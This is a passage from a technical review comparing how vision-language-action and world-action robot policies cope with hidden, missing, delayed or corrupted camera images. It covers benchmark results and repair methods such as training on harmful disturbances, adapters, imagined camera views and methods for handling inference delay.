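Neither benchmark in that study removes a camera or delays its frames. *LIBERO-VPro* does both. The three WAMs it tests average 66% to 67% over the 11 shared categories, compared with 56% to 64% for the three VLAs. The table shows the lowest and highest success rate within each type, in per cent.

| Category | VLAs | WAMs |
|---|---|---|
| Target object masked | 81.0 to 93.4 | 84.7 to 93.4 |
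| Receptacle masked | 54.3 to 95.7 | 91.1 to 96.8 |
| Interaction cues masked | 16.2 to 71.6 | 69.1 to 70.4 |
| Views contradict each other | 51.5 to 59.2 | 58.4 to 70.1 |
| State ambiguous | 70.7 to 88.2 | 91.3 to 94.7 |
| Temporary corruption | 70.9 to 82.8 | 67.9 to 86.0 |
| View missing | 22.7 to 29.3 | 10.1 to 21.0 |
| Camera out of date | 20.5 to 27.0 | 16.6 to 34.5 |
| Distractors | 61.3 to 70.9 | 69.5 to 69.8 |
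| Preconditions changed | 37.1 to 45.5 | 41.4 to 45.5 |
| Target shape changed | 79.3 to 85.4 | 86.4 to 88.2 |

Most of the WAMs' lead comes from the diagnostic categories. Over the six robustness categories, the WAMs average 53.0% and the VLAs 52.6%. OpenVLA-OFT also lowers the VLA average because it scores very low when interaction cues or the receptacle are masked. π0, a VLA, scores highest of all six models when interaction cues are masked.

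When a camera supplies stale frames, scores vary more among the world-action models (WAMs) than between WAMs and vision-language-action models. LingBot-VA, a WAM, has the highest score of all six models, and the other two WAMs have the two lowest.

The VLAs have their clearest advantage when camera views are missing. *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that the WAMs are more sensitive to changes in the expected set of camera images. FastWAM, for instance, joins its camera images into one picture before encoding it, so a black view changes part of that picture, whereas OpenVLA-OFT encodes each image separately. This difference could explain FastWAM's low score even if prediction played no role.

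### Why six models can't isolate prediction

Comparing three models of each type is weak evidence about the types. If type made no difference and the six models finished in a random order, one type would still take all of the top three places one time in ten. Chance alone would therefore produce about one such split in 11 categories. *LIBERO-VPro* reports three, in missing views, ambiguous states and changed target shapes. The odds of three or more splits arising by chance are hard to calculate because the same six models appear in every category.

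The models also differ in their pretraining data, size, image encoders and how they combine camera views. FastWAM doesn't predict future images when it runs, so grouping it with LingBot-VA mixes the effect of learning from video with the effect of using such predictions.

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested several kinds of prediction in otherwise similar policies. All of them worked better than training on actions alone, and predicting features that capture the meaning of an image worked best in unfamiliar conditions. However, the study attributes the differences between its policies and π0.5 to a combination of design choices.

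*VLANeXt Family* (2026) replaces a VLA's vision-language model with a video generator and keeps the rest of the recipe. This comparison is better controlled than one across six unrelated models. However, the replacement changes the pretrained network and adds video prediction at the same time, so the comparison can't separate those two effects.

### Feeding LingBot-VA its own predictions

*LIBERO-VPro* also tests how well a model can act on its own predicted frames. LingBot-VA, the only one of the six models that generates future frames, receives one real observation at the start, and its predictions replace all later camera input.

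| Suite | Normal | Own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97% | 81% |
| Spatial | 95% | 60% |
| Object | 98% | 52% |
| Long | 98% | 22% |
| Average | 97.0% | 53.8% |

Errors accumulate because each forecast starts from the previous one. Let e(k) be the error in the bowl's predicted position after k cycles. If each forecast multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error ε, then

e(k+1) = g · e(k) + ε

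Starting from a real image, with e(0) = 0, this gives

e(k) = ε · (g^k − 1) / (g − 1)

for g other than 1. If g is 1, the error is simply kε.

For example, suppose ε = 0.3 centimetres, g = 1.1 and the robot executes 16 actions per cycle. The error would reach 3.4 centimetres by the end of a 128-action task (8 cycles) and 17 centimetres by the end of a 320-action task (20 cycles). In normal operation, a real image arrives after every cycle and the error starts again from zero.

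The forecasts may also be too optimistic. If the model learned mainly from successful demonstrations, it may predict that the bowl is in the gripper even when the real gripper has missed. The robot would then move its empty gripper to the plate, because it would have no real image from which to detect the miss.

Task length can't be the only cause, because scores fell 46 points on the Object suite and only 16 on the Goal suite. Weaker training doesn't explain the Long result either, since that version came from LingBot-VA's own developers.

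The model's success in more than half of the trials after seeing only one real observation is still surprising. It succeeded in just 13% with one current camera and an out-of-date wrist camera. A forecast may therefore be a better substitute for a missing image than an old image is. But LIBERO layouts barely change, so a policy could sometimes succeed by repeating the usual movements. A useful control would replay the actions from a successful trial of the same task from a different starting position. If that also worked half the time, the forecasts would explain little of the model's success.

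### Which components bring robustness

Clémente and colleagues removed components one at a time from La-JEPA, a small WAM that predicts future image features during training but not when it runs. La-JEPA uses V-JEPA, an image encoder trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. Many other WAMs use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images so that it can reproduce their pixels.

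The first row of the table gives La-JEPA's success rates in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The RoboTwin policies were trained only on clean scenes, so the randomised scenes were not in their training data.

| Component removed | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 33.1 |
| Image augmentation | −2.4 | −13.0 | −2.4 | −15.1 |
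| V-JEPA features, replaced by a VAE | −1.4 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −28.4 |
| Adaptation of the image encoder | −0.9 | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Future prediction | −2.2 | −4.5 | −4.8 | −2.9 |
| Removing cameras at random in training | −0.2 | −4.0 | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Augmentation (altering the training images) and the choice of features had the largest effects in unfamiliar conditions. Prediction helped in all four tests, but on RoboTwin it helped at least as much in familiar scenes as in unfamiliar ones, so it seems to improve the policy in general rather than specifically protect it against unfamiliar images. Clémente and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-Plus comparison with three training runs using an earlier version of the recipe, and prediction added between 1.4 and 3.3 points.

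They also collected results for larger models that learned RoboTwin from clean scenes without earlier robot training. FastWAM succeeded in 77.8% of clean trials but only 1.9% of randomised ones. StarVLA, which builds on a vision-language model, scored lower in clean scenes (58.1%) but higher in randomised ones (10.6%). Learning from video didn't prepare FastWAM for randomised scenes, but when its training included them, its success rate there rose to 91.8%. The VAE may be partly responsible for the 1.9% score, since La-JEPA succeeded in only 4.7% of randomised trials when it used VAE features.

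Most rows in the table come from a single training run, and the LIBERO-Plus scores use the faulty instructions. The tests also don't include a missing camera or delayed camera frames.

### Steering a model's internal activations

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, tried to repair WAMs without retraining them. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally, for matching clean and disturbed inputs. The average difference gives a direction from disturbed towards clean:

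a = average of ( x_clean − x_disturbed )

The simplest repair adds this direction to the activations while the robot runs:

x ← x + γ · a

where γ sets the strength. A second method uses feedback, so it makes a larger correction when the activations are further from their target.

In two WAMs, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, a simple boundary could often separate the clean activations from the disturbed ones, but usually not in LingBot-VA. Steering was correspondingly more effective in the first two models, as these average success rates on selected LIBERO-Long tasks show.

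| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed direction | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |

For Cosmos-Policy, a fixed correction recovered 41 points under noise. The noisy images must therefore have contained enough information for many of the tasks, but the model failed to use it. Predicting the future did not prevent that failure. The result also shows that two world-action models can represent the same disturbance very differently, which is another reason not to treat them as a uniform group.

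Hong and colleagues didn't test any VLAs, so their results can't show which type is easier to repair. Their method needs examples of the particular disturbance, and its steering directions carry over only between some tasks. Steering can't recover the position of a bowl that no camera has seen.

### Does a WAM need future images when it runs?

Yuan and colleagues concluded from FastWAM that most of the benefit of video prediction comes from using it during training, so the robot can skip it at run time. Their evidence is sound for RoboTwin, where versions with and without run-time prediction performed almost equally, but the training data included the same kinds of randomised scenes as the test.

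*iWAM* repeated the comparison in unfamiliar settings. It trained two policies on DROID, a large collection of varied robot demonstrations, using the same video model for both. One was a FastWAM-style policy, which does not generate future images, and the other does generate them. On simulated tasks that neither had trained on, the FastWAM-style policy succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the image-generating policy in 96.7%. On a physical robot, they succeeded in 13.3% and 80.0% of trials, respectively. The FastWAM-style policy often handled the wrong object or gave up after a missed grasp.

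The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO. When researchers trained the video model and the action component in separate stages, forecasts raised the average score over four kinds of change from 51.3% to 54.4%. With objects in new positions, the score rose only from 10.5% to 10.9%, so forecasts did almost nothing to overcome the spatial prior.

The iWAM model nearly matches the forecasting policy's success in the DROID simulation, with about one-sixth of the delay. It runs the video model once and uses the internal features from that pass, without producing a finished image. The robot may therefore need some information about a possible future without needing a picture of it.

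FastWAM's claim holds for familiar tasks and fails in at least some unfamiliar ones. Neither study tested it with bad images. The three versions that Yuan and colleagues built would suit such a test, because they share a video model and a training recipe and differ mainly in how they use predictions of the future. All three could be run with the wrist camera blacked out, then frozen, then delayed. If the forecasting versions' performance dropped less than FastWAM's, that would be direct evidence that predicting the future makes a policy less dependent on its cameras.

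## Training and adapting policies for hidden and corrupted images

In experiments by Clémente and colleagues, altering the training images improved robustness more than predicting the future did. Other teams have tried to repair policies by changing the training data, the network or the policy's visual input, or by updating its parameters while the robot runs. Their gains range from a few percentage points to more than 25, mostly with little effect on performance with clean images. But nearly all the tests use noise, blur, changed lighting, distracting objects or a hidden target. None of the main experiments masks the gripper, so it is unclear whether these repairs would help with the failure that stands out in *LIBERO-VPro*.

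### Training on the most harmful disturbance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, continue training π0 on disturbed inputs. They assume that noise changes the image but not the scene, so the correct action stays the same. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks a disturbance from a list and applies it to the input.
2. The network learns to produce the demonstrator's actions from the disturbed input as well as from the clean one.
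3. The software records how much the disturbance increased the network's error, and uses this to choose later disturbances.

The choice is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The software picks the disturbance i with the highest score:

score(i) = r(i) + α √( ln n / n(i) )

Here r(i) is the increase in error that disturbance i causes, n is the number of training steps so far, n(i) is how many of those steps used disturbance i, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours harmful disturbances, and the second favours rarely used ones. Guo and colleagues also add small worst-case errors to the image pixels and the demonstrated actions.

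The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO. "Random choice" is π0 trained on randomly chosen disturbances, and "No bandit" is the full method without the scoring rule.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random choice | No bandit | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
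| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Image rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Image shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Extra objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 94.2 |

Averaged over the six image disturbances (all rows except the first and last), success rose from 63% to 90%. Without the bandit it reached 76%, so the choice of disturbance accounts for about half of the gain. Choosing disturbances at random made the policy 12 points worse in scenes with extra objects. Training on disturbed images can therefore cause new failures, even if the average hardly changes.

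The repair lowers the score on clean images by half a point and doesn't slow the robot down, because the network stays the same size. It improves on π0 by 14.0 points over all 17 disturbances, which include faults in the robot's movements and instructions. The 12.6-point gain in the paper's abstract is over BYOVLA, an earlier method that paints over irrelevant parts of the image while the robot runs and takes about 50 times as long per trial.

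On a physical robot, Guo and colleagues trained π0 and RobustVLA on one task with 25 demonstrations. Under disturbances, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the gap narrowed, with π0 at 65.0% and RobustVLA at 95.0%. The team applied the image disturbances in software here too, so the experiment doesn't test a dirty or failing camera.

None of the 17 disturbances is an occlusion. The closest is dead pixels, which are scattered over the image and leave most of the bowl visible. Masks would be easy to add, but the method's assumption would hold less well for them. If a mask hides the bowl in every view, the correct action stays the same, but the policy can no longer work it out from the image, so training may strengthen its spatial prior.

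### A curriculum followed by clean images

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that clean and disturbed images have conflicting effects on training, because clean images teach a policy to attend to fine detail and disturbed images teach it to ignore some of that detail. They therefore train in stages, first on disturbed instructions, then on disturbed images, and finally on clean data alone. In each of the first two stages, the disturbances grow from mild to severe. For a patch that hides part of the image, severity is the share of the image it covers.

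They tested which parts of this recipe matter on the original OpenVLA. The held-out disturbances are four kinds of noise that vary over time.

| Training | Image disturbances used in training | Held-out image disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Stages, but no mild-to-severe order | 46.1 | 64.4 |
| Stages, but no clean data at the end | 45.0 | 64.8 |
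| Full method | 51.3 | 68.6 |

The full method improved success by only 4 points on the image disturbances it had trained on and did not improve it on the held-out ones, even though the training had included steady versions of the same noise. The clean final stage clearly helped, but simply mixing the data worked about as well on images. Most of OpenVLA's headline gain of 12.6 points comes from disturbed instructions, where success rose by 21 points.

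This is one of the few training studies here that include occlusion. After the extra training, success with randomly placed patches rose from 35.8% to 39.8% for OpenVLA, from 94.5% to 95.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 87.3% to 92.3% for π0. The percentages are consistent with 400 trials per condition, so chance could explain some of these differences. OpenVLA-OFT's high score before the extra training suggests that the patches were mild or rarely covered anything important, whereas the random shapes in LIBERO-MOR hurt performance far more.

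Success on clean images changed by −1.0, −0.8 and +2.8 points for the three models. On a physical robot with OpenVLA-OFT, successes under colour changes rose from 4 to 6 in ten trials on one task and from 2 to 6 on the other. However, successes on clean images fell from 8 to 6 on the first task. These samples are too small to show whether the method reduces success in normal use.

The strength of the training noise also seems to matter. Under the stronger Gaussian noise from the RobustVLA tests, Xie and colleagues found that OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of trials before STRONG-VLA training and 1.0% after it, while RobustVLA succeeded in 60.9%. Under colour changes, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 69.3% of trials and RobustVLA in 38.1%. Neither method is better in general, so testers should check both the kinds and the strengths of disturbance used in training.

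### Breaking shortcuts with distractors

*PerturBot* deals with policies that see the scene clearly but follow the wrong cue. In most demonstrations the target fills the wrist view as the gripper approaches, so a policy can learn to reach for whatever is prominent there. The repair changes the training data in three ways:

- It inserts a distracting object into the wrist image, away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded action remains correct.
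- It adds detailed captions that state which object the robot handles, where it is and what the robot does with it.
- It adds segments from random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

With all three changes, π0.5's success on a physical pick-and-place test rose from 42% to 84% over 50 cases. An object held near the wrist camera diverted the robot in 20% of trials, down from 68%, and the robot lifted an empty gripper in 24% of trials, down from 82%. The distractor images alone reduced diversions to 36% and raised success to 52%.

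The controls suggest that the changes must suit the failure. Ordinary image noise and dropout raised success only to 44%, and doubling the demonstrations raised it to 48%. Distractors placed anywhere, including in the gripper's path, lowered it to 40%, because the recorded movement no longer fit the edited image.

Removing the wrist camera altogether reduced diversions even further, to 12%, but the robot then selected the instructed object in only 48% of trials, compared with 88% before. This policy resisted the distractor partly because it had lost the view it needed. *PerturBot* proposes a score that detects such false robustness without running the robot:

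score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

R measures how much the predicted action changes when it should stay the same, for example after someone adds an irrelevant object. S measures how much of the required change the policy makes when the action should differ, for example after the target moves. A policy that ignores the camera has R = 0 and S = 0, so its combined score is zero. Over 36 checkpoints, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success on tests aimed at the shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

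The method adds no computation when the robot runs, but it requires extra recordings with accurate labels. In simulated two-armed tasks, it raised the success rate from 70.7% to 73.4% in clean scenes and from 46.0% to 58.2% in unfamiliar randomised scenes. None of the tests hid the target or the gripper.

### Filtering image features with a new adapter

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the training images. In many VLAs, a small component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Fu and colleagues found that noise heavily damaged the image features at this point. They replaced the projector in VLA-Adapter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, with an "information-bottleneck adapter" meant to pass on only the information the task needs.

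The encoder describes each image patch with a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. Let X hold these numbers for all patches. The adapter then works in four steps:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the patches: G = (XW)ᵀX, where W is learned.
2. It turns each value into a weight between 0 and 1: A = sigmoid(τG), where τ is learned.
3. It transforms the original features into new ones, V, and combines them using the weights: Z = VA.
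4. It adds the result to the output of an ordinary projector: output = MLP(X) + tanh(λ)·Z.

Channels that describe the same object should vary together, unlike random noise. The filter is gentle because a value of zero in G gives a weight of 0.5, not 0. The ordinary projector in the last step preserves the fine detail that precise movements need.

Fu and colleagues report that success on LIBERO rose from 58.5% to 79.1%, averaged over 18 or 19 corruptions per suite at the three highest severities. Success on clean images stayed at about 96%. The paper's 35% improvement is relative; the absolute gain is 20.6 percentage points. Training included mild cropping and colour changes but none of the test corruptions, so the result is better evidence of protection against unforeseen noise than a test on familiar disturbances would be.

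The gain was much smaller on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. The average number completed under corruption rose from about 1.96 to 2.13. Fu and colleagues also adjusted one training setting for each type of task, so a new robot might need some tuning.

StableVLA was also tested under physical disturbances, with oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens. In pick-and-place trials, its success rate fell from 80% to 70% with oil and 60% with the cover. The original VLA-Adapter fell from 80% to 50% and 20%. π0.5 fell from 100% to 90% and 70%, so it lost slightly more than StableVLA with the cover but still succeeded more often in both conditions. Averaged over physical and digital disturbances, π0.5 had a higher success rate than StableVLA in three of the four tasks. The adapter is a good way to make its own base model more robust, but a small drop in success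 doesn't make StableVLA the best policy to use. Each condition had only ten trials, or ten for each severity.

The adapter can weaken misleading features, but it can't supply the position of an object that no camera shows. Fu and colleagues also didn't test a solid patch over the bowl, which differs from random noise.

### Imagining a view from another camera

Li and colleagues try to recover the missing evidence. Their model receives only the third-person image, generates what the wrist camera would show, and then chooses actions from both. They call this viewpoint imagination:

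p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, v, l)

The equation resembles the one for world-action models, except that v is another view of the present instead of an image of the future. During training, the model first learns to generate the wrist view from the third-person view, then learns to generate the view and the actions together. When the robot runs, the generated view replaces the image from a real wrist camera.

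On LIBERO-Occ, the model succeeded in 65.1% of trials, compared with 57.1% for UniVLA, the next-best policy without a wrist view. With a real wrist image, the same model reached 74.0%, so imagination closed roughly half of the gap between UniVLA and the model with a second camera. Without the real image, the model beat UniVLA by 7 to 9 points whether the occluder hid the object, the receptacle or both, but it still succeeded in only 25% of trials on the long tasks.

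Success under clean conditions was 90.8%, within the range of the other single-camera policies. The method needs no extra camera when the robot runs, but training requires matching images from both cameras, and the robot has to wait while the model generates the view. It isn't clear whether the training scenes contained occluders. Li and colleagues describe the training input as an occluded view, but also state that all models learned from the same demonstrations. If only their model saw occluded scenes in training, part of the gain may come from familiarity with occlusion.

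*AWAM* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates views along a whole camera path instead of a single view. At the start of a trial, it plans how a virtual camera could move to get a better view of the relevant objects. It builds a rough three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene from depth measurements, renders it from 21 points along the path and uses a video model to fill in surfaces that neither of the two real cameras has captured. The policy stores the resulting features in memory and uses them alongside the live images from both cameras.

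AWAM succeeded in 75.9% of LIBERO-Occ trials. The fair comparison is with the 74.0% that viewpoint imagination reached with a real wrist camera, since AWAM has one too, although AWAM also receives depth data. A version of AWAM that used only live images succeeded in 64.4% of trials, which is clearer evidence that the memory helps. A version that kept the planned path but didn't fill in unseen surfaces reached 69.0%.

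On a physical robot, AWAM succeeded in 85 of 90 trials with cluttered or partly hidden objects, compared with 66 for π0. But on LIBERO-Plus, AWAM succeeded in 60.7% of trials with image noise, compared with 79.0% for π0, so a method that helps with hidden objects doesn't necessarily protect against noise. The main evaluation has no unobstructed LIBERO trials, so it doesn't show whether AWAM's memory affects performance when the view is clear.

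### When the imagined view is wrong

A generated image can look convincing but show an object in the wrong place. If a cereal box hides a bowl from the third-person camera, several positions behind the box may fit the camera's view. The image model generates only one of them, probably one that was common in training, and the policy then steers towards a bowl that may not be there. Unlike a black frame, a clean generated image has no visible sign of the error.

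Li and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined view may be inaccurate when the third-person image contains little evidence, especially if both the object and the receptacle are hidden. Their results allow a rough estimate of how often the imagined view is good enough. If a correct imagined view were as useful as a real one and a wrong view always caused failure, 65.1/74.0, or 88%, of the views would have to be correct. The true share could be higher or lower, because an imagined view can be slightly wrong and a policy can sometimes succeed despite it.

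The policy can also fail if the generated output isn't a valid image. When Li and colleagues stopped training on wrist views in the second stage, the model mixed text into the image data and failed every trial.

AWAM's memory carries a different risk because it always shows the scene at the start of the trial. After the robot moves the bowl, the memory still shows it in the old place, and the policy needs the live images to correct this. That may be why AWAM scored slightly lower than FastWAM on the long tasks (41.0% against 44.2%). Geng and colleagues suggest rebuilding the memory after large changes in the scene.

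In simulation, a tester can save each imagined view and compare it with the real wrist image, which the simulator can render even if the policy doesn't receive it. The most useful measure is the distance between the target's positions in the two images. The tester should also move the target and then hide it, to see whether the model keeps drawing it in its usual place. On a physical robot, the software could generate several views from the same image and stop the arm if they disagree about the target's position. Agreement wouldn't prove that the views are right, since the same spatial prior could misplace the target in all of them.

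### Adapting while the robot runs

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents SALT, a method that doesn't require knowing the disturbance in advance. SALT learns from actions that the policy has planned but the robot hasn't yet carried out. Suppose a policy predicts six actions and the robot executes three before the next prediction. The three leftover actions cover the same moments as the first three actions of the new prediction. If the image becomes foggy between the two predictions, the leftover actions still come from a clear image.

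1. The software compares the current image features with those from the previous prediction. An unusually large change turns adaptation on for the rest of the trial.
2. It adjusts a small set of parameters so that the policy's output for the foggy image moves closer to the leftover actions.
3. The adjusted policy predicts a new chunk, and the robot executes the first part of it.
4. The unexecuted part of this chunk becomes the target for the next adjustment.

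Lee and colleagues tested SALT on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks with four kinds of blur and with fog, all at the highest severity. The table gives success rates in per cent. BID is a simpler method that generates several chunks and picks the one most consistent with earlier actions, without changing the policy.

| Model | Images | Unchanged policy | BID | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | clean | 71.5 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
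| SmolVLA | disturbed, average | 43.9 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | clean | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | disturbed, average | 58.7 | 63.1 | 66.0 |

Performance on clean images hardly changed. For GR00T, SALT was only 3 points better than BID, so much of the benefit may come from staying consistent with earlier plans. When the policy instead learned from its own predictions on the disturbed images, it did slightly worse than without any adaptation. In tests on a physical robot where someone switched off the lights or covered a camera, average task progress rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

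SALT needs no new demonstrations, but each adjustment takes an extra training step and a new prediction before the robot can continue. It also needs leftover actions, which a policy like OpenVLA-OFT doesn't have if it executes its whole chunk. If the lens is already dirty when the trial begins, SALT has no earlier plan from a clean image. The software could also miss a frozen camera, since it checks for a sudden change and a frozen image doesn't change.

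### The untested case of a hidden gripper

None of these methods' main experiments deliberately masks the gripper or the contact region. The random patches used by Xie and colleagues may sometimes cover the gripper, but they don't report those cases separately. *PerturBot* tests whether the robot notices an empty grasp while the gripper is in view. The closest evidence comes from Suh and colleagues, who train with black wrist images, but the third-person camera can still show the gripper.

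An obvious experiment is to add gripper masks to RobustVLA's list of disturbances. I expect this to work best for policies that also take joint readings as input. The masks should vary in shape and fill, or the policy may learn to handle only one kind of patch.

### Choosing a repair and testing it again

After any repair, the tester should repeat the clean trials and the test that revealed the failure, using the same starting positions. The tester should also add at least one disturbance that was absent from training, because a policy can learn to handle the training disturbances without becoming more robust in general. If the repair involved hidden objects, the tester should also move the target.

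| Failure found | Repair with evidence | Evidence | Tests to repeat, with one left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, dead pixels, or a shifted or rotated image | Train on the most harmful disturbance | 63% to 90% over six image disturbances, Guo and colleagues | Same disturbances at higher strength; fog as the left-out test |
| Noise, blur or weather effects that are hard to predict | Information-bottleneck adapter | 58.5% to 79.1%, Fu and colleagues | Same corruptions; a solid patch as the left-out test |
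| Blur or fog that begins during a task, with no chance to retrain | Adapt from leftover actions | Gains of 9 and 7 points, Lee and colleagues | Fault from the first step; a frozen camera as the left-out test |
| An object near the wrist camera diverts the robot | Distractor images, captions and relabelled failures | Diversions down from 68% to 20%, *PerturBot* | Instruct the robot to pick up the distractor; an unfamiliar distractor as the left-out test |
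| Target hidden from the only camera | Add a wrist camera if possible, otherwise imagine its view | 74.0% with a real wrist view, 65.1% with an imagined one, Li and colleagues | New occluders; a target that is both moved and hidden as the left-out test |
| Target partly hidden although the robot has two cameras and depth data | Memory built from imagined views | 64.4% to 75.9%, Geng and colleagues | Scene changes during the trial; image noise as the left-out test |
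| One camera turns black | Train with black frames | 22% to 94% for π0.5's third-person camera, Suh and colleagues | Each camera separately; a frozen image as the left-out test |
| Gripper or contact region hidden | No method tested directly; try training with gripper masks | None yet | Mask in one view and in both; a new mask shape and fill as the left-out test |

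## Training and running policies so that late images do less harm

The most common reason for a late image is the time the model takes to compute, which affects robots even if their cameras work perfectly. Several methods recover much of the success lost to this delay. However, none of the experiments described below delays one camera while the other stays current, so the gains may not hold when only one camera lags.

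### Inference delay

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defines the inference delay in control steps as

d = ⌊ inference time / control period ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A robot that acts 20 times a second has a control period of 50 milliseconds. If its model takes 200 milliseconds, d is 4.

The robot can hold still while the model computes the next chunk of actions (synchronous execution) or keep executing the previous chunk (asynchronous execution). In the asynchronous case, the first four actions of the new chunk are for time steps that have already passed, so the robot skips them. If it then executes the next ten, the last one runs 13 steps, or 650 milliseconds, after the cameras recorded the images.

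The delay depends on the hardware and the network. For π0 at 50 steps a second, Agouzoul lists theoretical estimates of one step on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090), two on a computer built into the robot, and 13 with a slow cloud connection. Measured times can be longer. *DEFLECT* reports 78.8 milliseconds for π0.5 on an RTX 4090, compared with the estimated 31.1 for π0. *DEFLECT* also rounds the delay up to a whole step, while Agouzoul rounds down, so 78.8 milliseconds at 30 steps a second counts as three steps in *DEFLECT* but would count as two under Agouzoul's definition. Rounding up is safer because a robot that can change chunks only at a control step has to wait for the next one.

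A late camera delays only its own view, while computing time adds the same delay to both views. The two delays add up. If the wrist image arrives 200 milliseconds late and the model takes another 200 to compute, the first action depends on a wrist image that is 400 milliseconds old and a third-person image that is 200 milliseconds old.

### Four ways to work around the delay

With asynchronous execution, the robot acts on old images. A new chunk of actions may also not continue smoothly from the previous one, which makes the arm jerk. The robot also can't correct a chunk once it has started. Agouzoul compared four methods, each aimed mainly at one of these problems.

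Real-time chunking (RTC) fits each new chunk of actions to those the robot is already committed to. Each time a policy such as π0 refines the new chunk, RTC pulls its early actions towards the committed ones, the earliest most strongly, so that the rest of the chunk continues the movement the robot is making. RTC needs no retraining, but it adds computation.

Training-time RTC teaches the policy itself to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. During training, the network receives the recorded actions that fall within a randomly chosen delay and learns to predict only the ones that follow. When the robot runs, the committed actions replace the recorded ones, with no extra computation.

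VLASH estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. If each action is a small displacement, the software can add up the committed actions:

ŝ(t+d) = s(t) + a(t) + … + a(t+d−1)

Here s(t) is the robot's current state and ŝ(t+d) its predicted state. Suppose the gripper is moving towards the bowl at 20 centimetres a second with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The policy receives the old image, but its joint readings place the gripper 4 centimetres further on. This corrects for the robot's own movement but can't show that someone has moved the bowl.

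A2C2 adds a small second network, which reads the newest images at every control step and adjusts the planned action:

executed action = planned action + correction

A2C2 leaves the large model unchanged, so it could in principle be combined with any of the other three methods. It is the only one of the four that can respond if a bowl moves after the large model has started computing.

### What the comparison found

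Agouzoul first tested the methods on Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics tasks in which the policy receives numbers instead of images. With an eight-step delay, plain asynchronous execution solved fewer than 40% of trials, while A2C2 solved more than 90%.

The LIBERO tests used SmolVLA, a small VLA that predicts actions in chunks of 50, with 400 trials per delay. The success rates in the table are approximate. The last column gives the extra computing time on an RTX 3090, where the unmodified model takes 405 milliseconds per chunk.

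| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous execution | 61% | 10% to 12% | none |
| RTC | 75% | 20% | 65 ms per chunk |
| Training-time RTC, delays up to 8 steps in training | 60% | 25% | none |
| VLASH, delays up to 16 steps in training | 57% to 61% | 56% | not measured |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 7 ms per control step |

A2C2 scored highest at delays of four steps or more. VLASH's scores hardly declined, but it received the robot's true future state instead of an estimate, which no physical robot could provide. Agouzoul therefore treats these scores as an upper bound.

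Some of the differences probably come from the test itself. RTC has nothing to correct when there is no delay, yet it scored 14 points above the unmodified policy. Its listed settings allow a new prediction after ten actions, whereas the main test executes 50, so RTC may have received new images more often. The robot also executes all 50 actions of each delayed chunk, apparently including those that were due during the delay, which would make the test harsher than ordinary asynchronous execution. *DelayOPSD* skips those actions and replans every ten actions, and in its tests plain asynchronous SmolVLA still succeeded in 70.4% of trials with a ten-step delay.

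VLASH did much worse in that study, although it was again given the true future state. When trained for every delay from zero to ten steps, π0.5 with VLASH succeeded in 76.4% of trials at the longest delay, compared with 86.6% for the unmodified policy. *DelayOPSD* explains that VLASH runs each new chunk from its first action, so the right chunk depends on the delay, but the policy isn't told what the delay is. Agouzoul saw a milder version of this on Kinetix, where training for long delays lowered performance at short delays by nearly 10 points. VLASH therefore suits a robot whose delay is known and steady.

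A2C2's lead is also uncertain outside simulation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting While Understanding*, included it as a baseline in 60 physical trials, where it succeeded in 40% and SmolVLA in 65%. They don't analyse why. The correction network may need more training data than a physical robot usually provides, or their version may have differed from the one tested in simulation.

### Learning from a later image

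During training, the software has the whole recording, including the images that the robot would have received if computing took no time. *DEFLECT* uses these later images to teach a policy that has only the earlier ones:

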